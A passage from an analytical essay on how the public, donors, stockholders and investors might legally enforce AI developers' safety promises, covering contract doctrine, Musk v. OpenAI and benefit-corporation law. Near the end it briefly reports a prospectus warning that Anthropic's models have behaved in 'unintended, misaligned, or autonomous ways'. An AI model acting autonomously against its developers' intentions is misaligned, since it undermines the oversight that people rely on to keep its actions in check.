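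| Anthropic: public benefit status | The board and a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires more | Four founders, the three directors they elect and one of the trust's directors |
| OpenAI: the foundation's right to appoint and remove directors | OpenAI Group's board, its stockholders and, ordinarily, the foundation | The people who sit on both boards, with enough stockholders |
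| OpenAI: public benefit status and the stated mission | OpenAI Group's board, its stockholders and the foundation | The people who sit on both boards, with enough stockholders |
| OpenAI: the safety committee's right of approval | OpenAI Group and the foundation | The people who sit on both boards |

An amendment that would make OpenAI's shares more valuable would probably get enough stockholder votes. If votes followed the shareholdings of October 2025, the foundation and Microsoft would together have held 53%. Later funding rounds have changed the proportions, but investors have little reason to oppose such an amendment. Stockholders are a real obstacle only to changes that would strengthen the mission at their expense.

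Anthropic's arrangement therefore involves more people who might disagree with one another. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and, as far as the published structure shows, do not also run it. OpenAI's arrangement gives its guardian a firmer veto, but the people who hold that veto also govern the company. I expect a disagreement about safety to surface sooner at Anthropic, where the trustees could elect directors who opposed the founders. Whether the trustees would win depends on the amendment rule that remains unconfirmed.

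OpenAI may try to renegotiate its terms before it sells shares to the public. One person Fortune interviewed in June would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. The foundation and OpenAI Group could prepare such a request together, but the attorneys general would have to approve it.

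## Can the public sue as the intended beneficiary of a safety promise?

People outside an AI company would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model, but they belong to none of the coalitions that could change Anthropic's or OpenAI's governance terms. American law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a contract as third-party beneficiaries, if the parties meant to give them that right. Members of the public rarely qualify, because a contract may benefit many people without the parties meaning to give them that right. Even when someone qualifies, the parties can often cancel the right before anyone has used it.

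### How outsiders gained the right to sue

In November 1857, a man named Holly lent $300 to a man named Fox. Holly owed Lawrence the same amount, due the next day, so Fox promised Holly that he would repay the loan by paying Lawrence. Fox didn't pay, and when Lawrence sued him, Fox objected that he had promised Lawrence nothing. In *Lawrence v Fox* (1859), New York's highest court upheld a jury's award to Lawrence. Judge Hiram Gray held for the majority that if one person makes a promise to another for the benefit of a third, the third can sue.

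Judge Comstock dissented from the decision that established the doctrine. He reasoned that Holly could have told Fox at any time to repay him directly, or the two could have cancelled the promise, and he did not see how Lawrence could have a right in an arrangement that others controlled. Gray doubted that Holly could have released Fox, but answered that the court didn't have to decide this because nobody had released him.

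Other states were slow to follow. Massachusetts did not approve the doctrine until 1979, according to Open Casebook's *Third Party Beneficiaries*. That year the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Courts often follow this summary of contract law but don't have to.

Under section 302 of the Restatement, only intended beneficiaries can sue, not incidental ones. An outsider must meet two conditions to be an intended beneficiary. First, giving the outsider a right must be an appropriate way to carry out the parties' intentions. Second, either the promised performance must pay money that one party owes the outsider, as Fox's payment would have done, or the circumstances must show that the party who obtained the promise wanted the outsider to benefit from it. If a developer hires a builder to put a data centre in a small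 town, the café next door is only an incidental beneficiary, even if it gains customers.

California, where both Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has its own test. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019), in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, set it out in a dispute about wages. Sharmalee Goonewardene worked for a travel company, Altour, which hired ADP to run its payroll. She claimed that she had been short of overtime pay from 2005 to 2012 because ADP had calculated her wages carelessly, and she sued ADP for breaking its contract with Altour. The court required her to show three things:

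1. She would in fact benefit from the contract.
2. A motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit. It was not enough that they knew it might follow.
3. Letting her sue would be consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

A judge asks how lawsuits by outsiders would affect the contracting parties' goals, even if the parties didn't think about such lawsuits when they made the contract. Goonewardene lost because companies ordinarily hire a payroll firm for their own benefit. Her suit would also have worked against the aims of her employer, Altour, since a payroll firm that had to defend itself in every wage dispute would charge employers more.

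### Promises made to a government

Many safety commitments are promises to a government, and courts are especially reluctant to let the public enforce those. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a company had agreed to supply water to a city's fire hydrants for an annual fee per hydrant. A fire spread to Moch's warehouse and destroyed it. Moch alleged that the company knew about the fire and could have supplied enough water to stop it, but did not. The New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim because Moch was only an incidental beneficiary of the city's contract. It also held that merely failing to supply water was not negligence towards the public. Cardozo, who also wrote the opinion in *Beatty*, thought it improbable that the company had meant to accept a potentially crushing liability to everyone in the city.

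Section 313 of the Restatement makes this a general rule. A company that promises a government to do something for the public does not ordinarily owe individuals compensation for the consequences of breaking that promise, such as a burnt warehouse. It can owe compensation if the terms of the promise provide for it. An injured person can also sue the company directly if the government is itself liable to them for the damage and the suit is consistent with the contract and the law authorizing it.

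The rule can defeat claims even by people whom a government set out to help. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.*, Chief Justice Wright (1974) considered a lawsuit by residents of East Los Angeles against three companies. The companies had agreed with the US Department of Labor to open factories in a disused Los Angeles jail, train 1,600 disadvantaged residents of the area, and employ them for at least a year. The residents who sued alleged that the companies collected about $1.25 million but created only 276 jobs, and wrongfully ended 229 of them.

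The residents lost four to three. Wright accepted that the government had wanted them to benefit, but he regarded their jobs as a means of improving the neighbourhood. The contracts also gave a government official the first decision on factual disputes and limited what the companies would have to pay. Socoma, for instance, owed the government a refund of about $1,460 for each job it failed to provide, while the residents claimed $5,550 per job in lost wages and training. The dissenters replied that the contracts identified a definite group of people and promised them wages, so helping them was itself one of the contracts' purposes.

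Wright contrasted *Martinez* with a case in which twelve veterans had bought badly built houses. The builder had promised the government to follow certain specifications, and a court let the veterans sue because the legislation allowed the government to obtain compensation for buyers. A developer's promise to a government to protect everyone from catastrophe resembles the builder's promise much less than the one in *Martinez* did. It covers a larger group, and usually nothing in it suggests that individuals should receive money.

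A statute can create another obstacle. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed a standard agreement with the federal government that capped the prices they charged clinics for the poor. A county that ran such clinics sued nine companies for overcharging. The Court held that the clinics could not sue under the agreement because it only repeated the companies' duties under a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue.

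The Court also worried that thousands of clinics would bring uncoordinated cases with conflicting results, and it noted that the price data they would need to prove a violation was secret by law. Government enforcement had been weak, and inspectors had estimated that clinics overpaid by $3.9 million in one month. Congress had responded by giving the responsible agency more power, and the Court took this as a sign that Congress did not want private lawsuits.

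*Astra* matters for AI because legislatures have begun to require safety policies. If a statute leaves enforcement to officials, a resident probably can't enforce it by suing on an agreement in which a company promises to obey it. This objection is weaker against a promise that a government negotiated separately and that goes further than the statute. The Court did not decide whether an agency could give outsiders a right to sue by writing it into a contract. The drug agreement contained no such term, as SCOTUSblog, a website about the Court, points out.

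### A right that the parties can take away

Even if a contract makes a city's residents intended beneficiaries of a developer's promise to wait for an outside audit, the parties may still be able to change or cancel that promise. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries* explains that, under Section 311 of the Restatement, they can do so until the residents have sued to enforce the promise, have relied on it and would lose by the change, or have agreed to the promise at the request of one of the parties. A similar limit in California's Civil Code, dating from 1872, lets a beneficiary enforce a contract "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it".

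This puts the residents at risk of both renegotiation and breach. If the developer releases the model on Tuesday without the audit, they can sue. But if it gets the investor to sign an amendment on Tuesday and releases the model on Wednesday, they may have no claim. A suit filed on Monday might have been in time, but the residents would have had no reason to suspect anything then.

In law, a right vests when the parties can no longer remove it without the beneficiary's consent. In the running example, early release costs outsiders $300 million. That loss counts in the survival condition only once their right has vested, and it is then large enough to keep the audit term in force.

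Most residents would struggle to reach that point. Someone who merely felt safer has not relied on the promise the way a hospital has if it built its software around the developer's audited models. Agreeing to the promise counts only if the developer or the investor asked for it, and they have little reason to ask.

The parties can choose a different rule when they write the contract. They can keep the power to change the benefit indefinitely, as a standard life insurance policy lets its owner name a new beneficiary. They can also give up that power from the start by requiring the beneficiary's consent to any change. They then can't remove this requirement without the beneficiary's agreement, whereas two parties who promise only each other never to amend a contract can always agree to cancel that promise, as *Beatty* and *Rock Advertising* showed.

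In *Lawrence*, Comstock cited *Price v. Easton*, an English case in which an employer promised to pay a worker's £13 debt out of his wages. The creditor could not sue the employer because he was not a party to the arrangement. Parliament changed the general rule with the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to confer a benefit on them, unless in the second case the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to be able to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the person need not exist yet, so a term could protect people born after the parties sign.

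The Act also makes it easier for a beneficiary to stop a change. The parties can no longer remove the right once the beneficiary has told the promisor (the party who made the promise) that they assent to the term, or has relied on it and the promisor knows this or should have foreseen it. So under English law, a resident could protect the right by writing to the developer on the day the contract became public, without waiting to be asked. But the parties can prevent this by reserving the power to make changes or by stating that outsiders have no rights under the contract.

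### Applying the tests to AI companies' promises

It is uncertain how courts would apply these tests. Lower courts ruled for the outsiders in both *Goonewardene* and *Astra* before higher courts reversed them. Bruce's law review article *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* treats the case of the same name as evidence that courts need more workable criteria.

The public may be unable to sue as the intended beneficiary of a published safety policy because the policy may not be a contract. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and people who read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on its website give Anthropic nothing. The company also describes the policy as voluntary, and its board can rewrite it.

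Employees have a better argument, because they give their work in return. But in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a telephone company drop a policy that promised its managers job security unless a change materially affected its business plan. The company did not have to show that such a change had occurred. The court held that an employer may end a policy with no fixed end date after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits employees have already earned. Anthropic kept its promise to pause in force for 29 months, which might well be a reasonable time. It announced the new version on the day it took effect, so an employee could argue more strongly that it gave no reasonable notice.

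If a safety policy did count as a contract, the closest case would be Oakland's lawsuit against the National Football League. The city sued over the Raiders' move to Las Vegas, accusing the league of ignoring its own relocation policy. The league had adopted and amended the policy after losing an antitrust case and negotiating with an association of mayors, according to the legal research service Midpage. The policy listed 12 factors for the clubs to consider but left the decision to a three-quarters vote of the clubs. Oakland complained that the owners "went through the motions", Legal Newsline reports.

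The California Court of Appeal rejected Oakland's claim in *City of Oakland v. The Oakland Raiders* (2022). According to the law firm Severson, Oakland met the first two parts of the *Goonewardene* test because it benefited from the policy and one purpose of the policy was to help cities that hosted teams. It lost because letting a city enforce the policy would have been inconsistent with the policy's objectives.

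A public lawsuit to enforce Anthropic's policy would probably fail for the same reason. The public would benefit if Anthropic followed the policy, and preventing catastrophes is plausibly one of the company's motivating purposes. But the policy leaves the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, just as the league left relocations to its clubs. A judge would have trouble concluding that Anthropic expected the public to challenge those decisions in court.

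St. Louis did better after losing the Rams to Los Angeles. According to Villanova University's *All-out Blitz*, it made a similar claim to be a beneficiary of the league's relocation rules and eventually obtained a settlement. A settlement does not bind later courts, and St. Louis had other claims. Still, a plaintiff with a doubtful right can sometimes get a settlement if the defendant would rather pay than go to trial.

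Someone who relied on a policy might instead use promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise binding without a contract. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a company must reasonably have expected its promise to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, the promise must have had that effect, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. When Anthropic wrote "We commit to pause training" in 2023, it made a clear promise, and an engineer may have turned down another job because of it. Anthropic would reply that the policy also allowed amendments, so nobody could reasonably rely on it to stay the same.

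Even a successful claim might not produce a pause. Under section 90, a court can limit the remedy to what justice requires. If the engineer gave up $50,000 a year in pay, the court could award that money and let training continue. Most members of the public could not use the rule because they did nothing differently in response to the promise.

Pledges to governments raise the same problem about exchange. The government promised companies nothing definite in return for their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI's memorandum with California's Attorney General looks more like a contract, since the Attorney General agreed not to oppose the restructuring. But it is a promise to an official for the benefit of the public, and the Attorney General can take disputes to court. The reasoning in *Martinez* would count against a resident who tried to enforce the memorandum, unless one of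 its terms gave residents the right to do so.

A contract between a developer and its investors clearly includes an exchange, and section 313 does not apply because no government is involved. Whether residents could enforce the audit term would depend on why the parties agreed to it. If the investor wanted to protect its shares from a scandal, residents would benefit only incidentally. If the contract stated that the audit was meant to protect the public, residents could probably show a motivating purpose. They would still have to persuade a judge that their lawsuits were consistent with the parties' expectations, and an investor who negotiated the right to waive the audit did not expect residents to insist on it.

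### Is a higher risk an injury?

A plaintiff in a US federal court must also have suffered a concrete injury, or be about to suffer one, whatever rights a contract gives. The Supreme Court's leading recent case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people seek damages. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files, and the Court held that the risk that they would be sent out later was not by itself an injury for which those people could claim damages.

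A risk of harm can be enough to sue when the plaintiff asks for an order to prevent the harm, but the risk must be imminent and substantial. Suppose an unaudited release adds a one-in-a-million chance of being killed for each resident of a city of a million people. That is one expected death, but an individual resident can point only to the one-in-a-million risk.

Organisations have sometimes overcome this by adding up their members' risks. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that would give a person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of developing non-fatal skin cancer. A federal appeals court allowed the challenge because two to four of the group's nearly half a million members could expect to get cancer. But in a 2009 case, the Supreme Court refused to rely on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member of a group would be harmed.

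The calculation would also be much harder for AI. Scientists could estimate how many cancers a thinner ozone layer would cause, but no one has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI models. Residents might need the results of the audit to prove that skipping it put them in danger.

The federal requirement that a plaintiff show an injury is a limited obstacle to a contract claim, because state courts hear most contract cases and California's courts do not have to apply it. If a developer moved the case to federal court and the judge found no injury, the judge would have to send it back to state court. Federal judges also disagree about whether a breach of contract is itself an injury. The requirement is a greater obstacle to claims that only federal courts can hear.

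### How good are the reasons for excluding the public?

Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability is convincing when outsiders ask for compensation. A water company that charges a small annual fee per hydrant cannot insure a whole city against fire, and a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. The worry is much less convincing when outsiders ask a court to order the developer to keep its promise. An order to wait for the audit delays the developer by three months, which costs it $100 million in the running example, whether one resident or a million asked for the order. The text of section 313 is about compensation, so it leaves some room for such an order, though courts might refuse one for the other reasons given in *Martinez* and *Astra*.

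The Supreme Court's concern about uncoordinated lawsuits also applies to lawsuits seeking court orders. Suppose each lawsuit has a 2% chance of persuading a judge to halt a release temporarily. If 50 groups sue before different judges, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A rival could pay for some of the lawsuits. But a contract could send every claim to one court and make its first decision binding on everyone, so the developer would face a single 2% chance of a temporary halt.

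A better objection is that companies would promise less. If every detailed safety policy exposed its publisher to lawsuits from strangers, the publisher's lawyers would remove the details. The public would lose information that researchers and journalists now use to criticise companies, and would gain few enforceable promises. This is a good reason not to treat existing policies as contracts, but it does not count against enforcing a right that a company knowingly agreed to give.

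The usual rule also assumes that a party to the contract will enforce it. The city could have sued the water company in *Moch*, the government could demand refunds in *Martinez*, and Goonewardene could sue her employer directly. An investor who gains from an early release has no such reason to act. In the earlier case of *Lucas v. Hamm*, California's Supreme Court let people named in a will sue the lawyer who had drafted it, partly because, as Cantil-Sakauye explains, the client was dead and nobody else could carry out the client's purpose. Residents could similarly argue that an investor who wants the audit skipped won't enforce the term. The analogy is imperfect because the investor, unlike the dead client, may have changed its mind. It works best if the contract shows that the parties foresaw such a change and wanted the audit to go ahead anyway.

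### Writing a right for the public

A developer could give the public an enforceable right by using fairly ordinary contract terms. Each term below addresses a particular obstacle.

| Term | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|
| The developer makes the promise in a signed agreement and receives something in return | A published policy may not be a contract |
| The agreement names a class of people, such as the residents of California, and states that protecting them is a purpose and that they may enforce it | Courts treat the public as incidental beneficiaries |
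| Nobody can amend or waive the promise without the beneficiaries' consent | The parties can otherwise cancel the right until it vests |
| Beneficiaries can ask only for an order to comply, or for a fixed and limited payment | Unlimited liability |
| One court hears all claims, and its first decision binds everyone | Repeated and conflicting lawsuits |
| The developer publishes the auditor's decision a set number of days before release | Outsiders may learn of a breach too late to prevent it |

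Lawyers who represent companies generally want the opposite. Many commercial contracts state that they give outsiders no rights. After Oakland's case, the Cal Corporate Law blog post *Should Contracts Abjure Any Unstated Motivating Purposes?* (2022) asked whether contracts should also disclaim purposes they do not mention. A developer would probably need a strong reason to accept the terms in the table, such as a government making them a condition of something the developer wanted.

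The hardest term to write is the one about who must consent to amendments. If every resident of California had to agree, the developer could not make even an obvious correction, such as replacing an auditor that had closed. If a majority could agree on behalf of everyone, the developer would have to organise something like a state election. The contract could instead name one organisation to act for the residents, but the developer could then seek a waiver from that organisation alone. Charitable trusts also have too many beneficiaries to ask, and the law relies mainly on attorneys general to enforce them.

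## Can donors or shareholders enforce a company's public purpose?

When someone gives a hospital money for medical research, nobody can list the patients who may one day benefit, and those patients ordinarily can't sue if the hospital spends the money on a car park. The donor has usually given up control of the gift, and a charity has no stockholders to object. State law therefore relies mainly on the attorney general to enforce charitable purposes for the public. Limiting who can sue also protects charities from lawsuits by people who simply dislike what they do.

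Attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, as Tallarita points out, so the law lets a few other people sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained how this came about in California in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, which is property that its holder must use for a charitable purpose. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", a stake the general public does not share. The court wanted to spare charities from harassment, but it reasoned that a charity's managers are few and already have a duty to look after it. A California statute also lets a nonprofit's directors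 sue, along with people who have a contractual or property interest in its assets.

Whether donors can sue has been less clear. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, from 1959, excluded the settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, from those who can sue to enforce it. In 2012, its successor expressly included the settlor. Between those dates, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had funded at UCLA. The foundation complained that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. It could sue even though, if UCLA failed to meet the gift's conditions, the money would go to another medical school rather than back to the foundation.

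The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have the clearest right to sue over its purpose, but nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. The one major lawsuit came from a donor.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million by September 2020, partly in quarterly payments of $5 million and partly as rent for its offices. By 2017, the founders had realised they would need more money than donations could bring in. Musk told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, gave a similar assurance. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a for-profit company three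 months later, "then it was a lie".

Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and then moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July and another $10 billion in January 2023.

Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, deceived him about staying a nonprofit, and unjustly enriched themselves with his donations. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), he asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust, unwind the for-profit structure, and remove Altman.

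In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. No written agreement set conditions on the gifts. Emails from 2017 gave some support for a trust, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. According to Local News Matters, she still agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm", and she put the charitable trust claim on a fast track.

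Commentators disagreed about what had stopped Musk. Lovely's *What the headlines miss about the latest decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI lawsuit* treated standing as the obstacle, while *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* disputed this. The second fits the judge's words better, because at that stage she found Musk's standing as a settlor sufficient. But his standing is hard to separate from his claim, because a donor is a settlor only if the gift created a trust. If it did not, Musk would have lost both.

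Before the trial, OpenAI argued again that Musk lacked standing, because California had never adopted the 2012 rule on settlors and because he had in any case given up his interest by donating through intermediaries. Most of these were donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a donor's money and pass it to charities the donor recommends. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She wrote that California courts routinely consult the newer Restatement, and that Musk also had a special interest because he had kept the right to advise the funds and they had sent the money where he advised. If using an intermediary removed a donor's standing, a large share of charitable trusts would lose a possible enforcer.

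The judge left for trial whether a trust existed. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can, even if the charity already pursues that purpose. Musk said he gave his money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use. OpenAI said he had made an ordinary gift to support its mission.

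Neither of the terms Musk alleged was about safety. The founders had agreed that safety should be a "first-class requirement", but Musk did not claim to have made it a condition of his gifts. A court enforcing his terms could have required OpenAI to publish a model that would have been safer kept private. A donor's right to sue covers the promises that donor obtained, which may not include the ones the public needs.

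### Too late

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the charitable trust claim, whether Musk had sued in time. They decided he had not, and reached the same conclusion on the unjust enrichment claim. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

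Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. Each claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before its cut-off date. Musk said he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023. But Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". However, the judge had seen no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the cap on profits was or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

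A time limit of this kind makes it harder to enforce a purpose that a company abandons gradually. Suppose a donor gives a developer money on condition that outsiders audit its models. In the first year, the developer lets its own staff do a small part of the audit, and by the fifth year they do all of it. A judge might consider a lawsuit in the first year trivial, but by the fifth year the developer could argue that the donor had known about the change for too long to sue. The donor might answer that the audit of each new model was a separate breach with its own time limit, but that would depend on the wording of the condition.

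The court did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke the trust's terms, or what a judge should do about a completed conversion. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors also never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire its employees for a rival. The ruling on donors' standing is useful to future donors, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and no appeals court has reviewed it in this case.

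Musk promised to appeal. The court had set aside antitrust claims for a second phase of the case, so he could not ordinarily appeal until the whole case was over. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the first phase. As of August 2026, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). She had sent the whole dispute to a mediator in July. Musk's company xAI filed an appeal around the same time, but in a different case about trade secrets.

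### Can a contract describe a mission?

Tallarita wrote about an earlier lawsuit, which Musk filed in 2024 and later withdrew. In it, Musk relied on what he called OpenAI's founding agreement, but Tallarita doubted that this was a real contract. Even if it was, it committed OpenAI to developing AI for the public benefit only "when applicable", and the board would decide when that was.

A more careful donor could have written a detailed contract. Tallarita suggests that it might forbid the nonprofit to sell or license its assets to for-profit firms, or forbid stock options for executives, which give them a reason to favour profit. But he thinks no contract can specify whom the board should hire as chief executive, when to dismiss that person, or how to balance business and social needs in unforeseen situations. A contract that tried would be impractical, and parts of it might be invalid. A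 company bound by too many fixed rules also could not compete at the frontier. The board must therefore keep wide discretion, so the mission depends on the character and incentives of its members.

This argument is strong against a contract to pursue a mission but weaker against a narrow promise such as the audit term, because a judge can find out whether an outside auditor passed a model without deciding what benefits humanity. Someone who wants an enforceable safety commitment would therefore do better to specify a few things the company must or must not do, and accept that the board will decide everything else.

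Musk's lawsuit had to rely on guesses about much of what happened inside OpenAI, so Tallarita recommends that AI companies disclose as much as listed companies do, including their major contracts and deals with insiders. The later case supports this recommendation, since Brockman's notes became known only because OpenAI had to hand over documents in the litigation. Tallarita also draws from the lawsuit the lesson that a company should give outsiders both the power to enforce its mission and a strong incentive to use that power.

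Musk had a strong commercial incentive to sue, because xAI competes with OpenAI. A rival will not overlook a breach out of friendship, and it has the money for a long trial. But it gains from any delay to its competitor, even if the delay makes no one safer. After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. A rival might also drop its claim in return for a commercial concession.

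### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are not charities, and people who buy their shares are not donors. Their directors must weigh the public's interests against profit, but under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, this requirement does not create a duty to the public or to the people their company affects. A board may fail in its duty if it approves an unaudited release without considering the residents of its city, but those residents cannot sue.

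Stockholders can sue to enforce a company's public purpose if they own enough shares. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares when they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

The exception for listed companies greatly lowers the threshold at Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports an offer price of $83 a share, so the threshold was $2,000,000 ÷ $83, or about 24,100 shares. A group of 241 people with 100 shares each could have met it. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at over $1 trillion, so without the exception, plaintiffs would have needed more than $20 billion of stock. The number of shares required falls as the price rises. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the stock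 closed at $88.91 on its second day, and at that price about 22,500 shares would be enough.

OpenAI Group has not listed its shares, so its stockholders need the full 2% of the stock to sue. That is about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation reported around the time of the verdict. Few holders apart from Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation are likely to have that much. If OpenAI goes public, many more people will be able to sue.

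A safety organisation could therefore gain the right to sue Anthropic's directors by buying $2 million of the company's shares, which it would still own afterwards. It would have to buy them in advance, because stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares at the time of the conduct they are challenging.

### Why stockholders rarely sue over the balance

The legal standard is a much bigger obstacle than money. Section 365 treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board reads its safety team's report, hears that a rival will launch next week, and votes to skip the audit. The plaintiffs would have to show that no sensible person would have voted that way. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so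 a board that gave public safety a little weight and profit a great deal might well meet this standard. Owning stock does not automatically give a director a conflict of interest.

The same lenient test protects a board that delays a model for safety reasons. Stockholders who sued over a lost $100 million would have to show that no sensible person could have preferred the audit. This protection is probably the more useful effect of the law, but it helps only when the directors already want to be careful.

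Plaintiffs who win may not gain much. A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Since 2020, a failure to balance the interests properly has not counted as either for this purpose, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Plaintiffs are therefore left mainly with court orders, which could stop a release if they learned about it in time but would come too late once people had downloaded the model's weights.

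Stockholders who sue also share in the profits from the conduct they object to. Someone with $2 million of stock in a company worth $1 trillion owns 0.0002% of it, so if the company gains $100 million by skipping a safety audit, that stockholder gains $200. This is too little to discourage a lawsuit, but the stockholder would also have to spend perhaps $1 million on lawyers to win an order that costs the company money, so only someone who cares about safety for nonfinancial reasons would sue.

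Larger holders have more to lose by suing. Zinner's figures from the final prospectus put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Neither can vote on general matters, but both should be able to sue, because section 367 counts shares and their value and does not mention votes. Amazon's share of the $100 million would be $14.6 million. Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic and would earn less if it trained fewer models. In the terms of the survival condition, their performance interest in the audit is probably negative.

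Some stockholders have different incentives. An investor who expects a dangerous release to ruin the company has a financial reason to object. Employees with valuable shares may care about safety and know what the board was told, though they would be suing the people who run their employer. But the law gives the right to sue in proportion to ownership, and stockholders who own more usually gain more when the company earns more.

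OpenAI Group's charter gives stockholders a better argument. It requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they have no competing interests to balance. A stockholder would have to prove that the directors considered profit, which meeting minutes might show, rather than that they struck an unreasonable balance. Section 367 covers lawsuits over balancing, so its 2% threshold may not apply to this claim. No court seems to have tested the point, and stockholders would still have little financial reason to sue.

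### Lawsuits over false safety claims

Investors sue far more readily when a company has misled them. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that it knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money by relying on the statement. Buyers who can trace their shares to a public offering can sue more easily over errors in the offering documents, because they do not have to prove that the company knew about them. Investors do not need to hold $2 million of stock to bring either kind of claim. One investor can sue on behalf of thousands, and the lawyers take their fee from whatever they recover, so a large case can be funded even if each investor lost little.

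Suppose a listed developer tells investors that an outside auditor approves every model before release, then secretly skips an audit, and its share price falls by $5 when the truth comes out. If investors bought 10 million shares while the false statement stood, they might claim $50 million. If they have an even chance of winning, the claim is worth $25 million, well below the $100 million that the developer and its investors gained from the early release. Still, the risk of such a claim gives the developer's lawyers a reason to check that its safety statements are true, which few other rules discussed so far do.

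The developer can avoid the claim by announcing beforehand that it will skip the audit. Investors who know this have not been deceived, and the model comes out just as early. The claim also fails if the share price doesn't fall. Investors might be pleased that the company beat its rival by three months, and then the people who bought shares have lost nothing, however much danger the release created for everyone else.

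Making a promise sincerely and later abandoning it is not fraud either. California law, which governed Musk's fraud claim, treats a promise as a false statement if the person who made it never intended to keep it. Brockman's notes were useful to Musk because they were evidence of what Brockman intended at the time, and such evidence is rare. An investor alleging that Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause training was fraud would need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, and none has come to light.

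Fear of these lawsuits can also make companies promise less. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. That warning will make it harder for investors to claim later that they did not know the risk. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's first filing that it would not slow the development of frontier models on its own, and that it played down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety. Someone who bought shares after reading that filing could hardly claim to have been deceived if Anthropic refused to pause while its rivals carried on.

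## What can attorneys general and regulators enforce?

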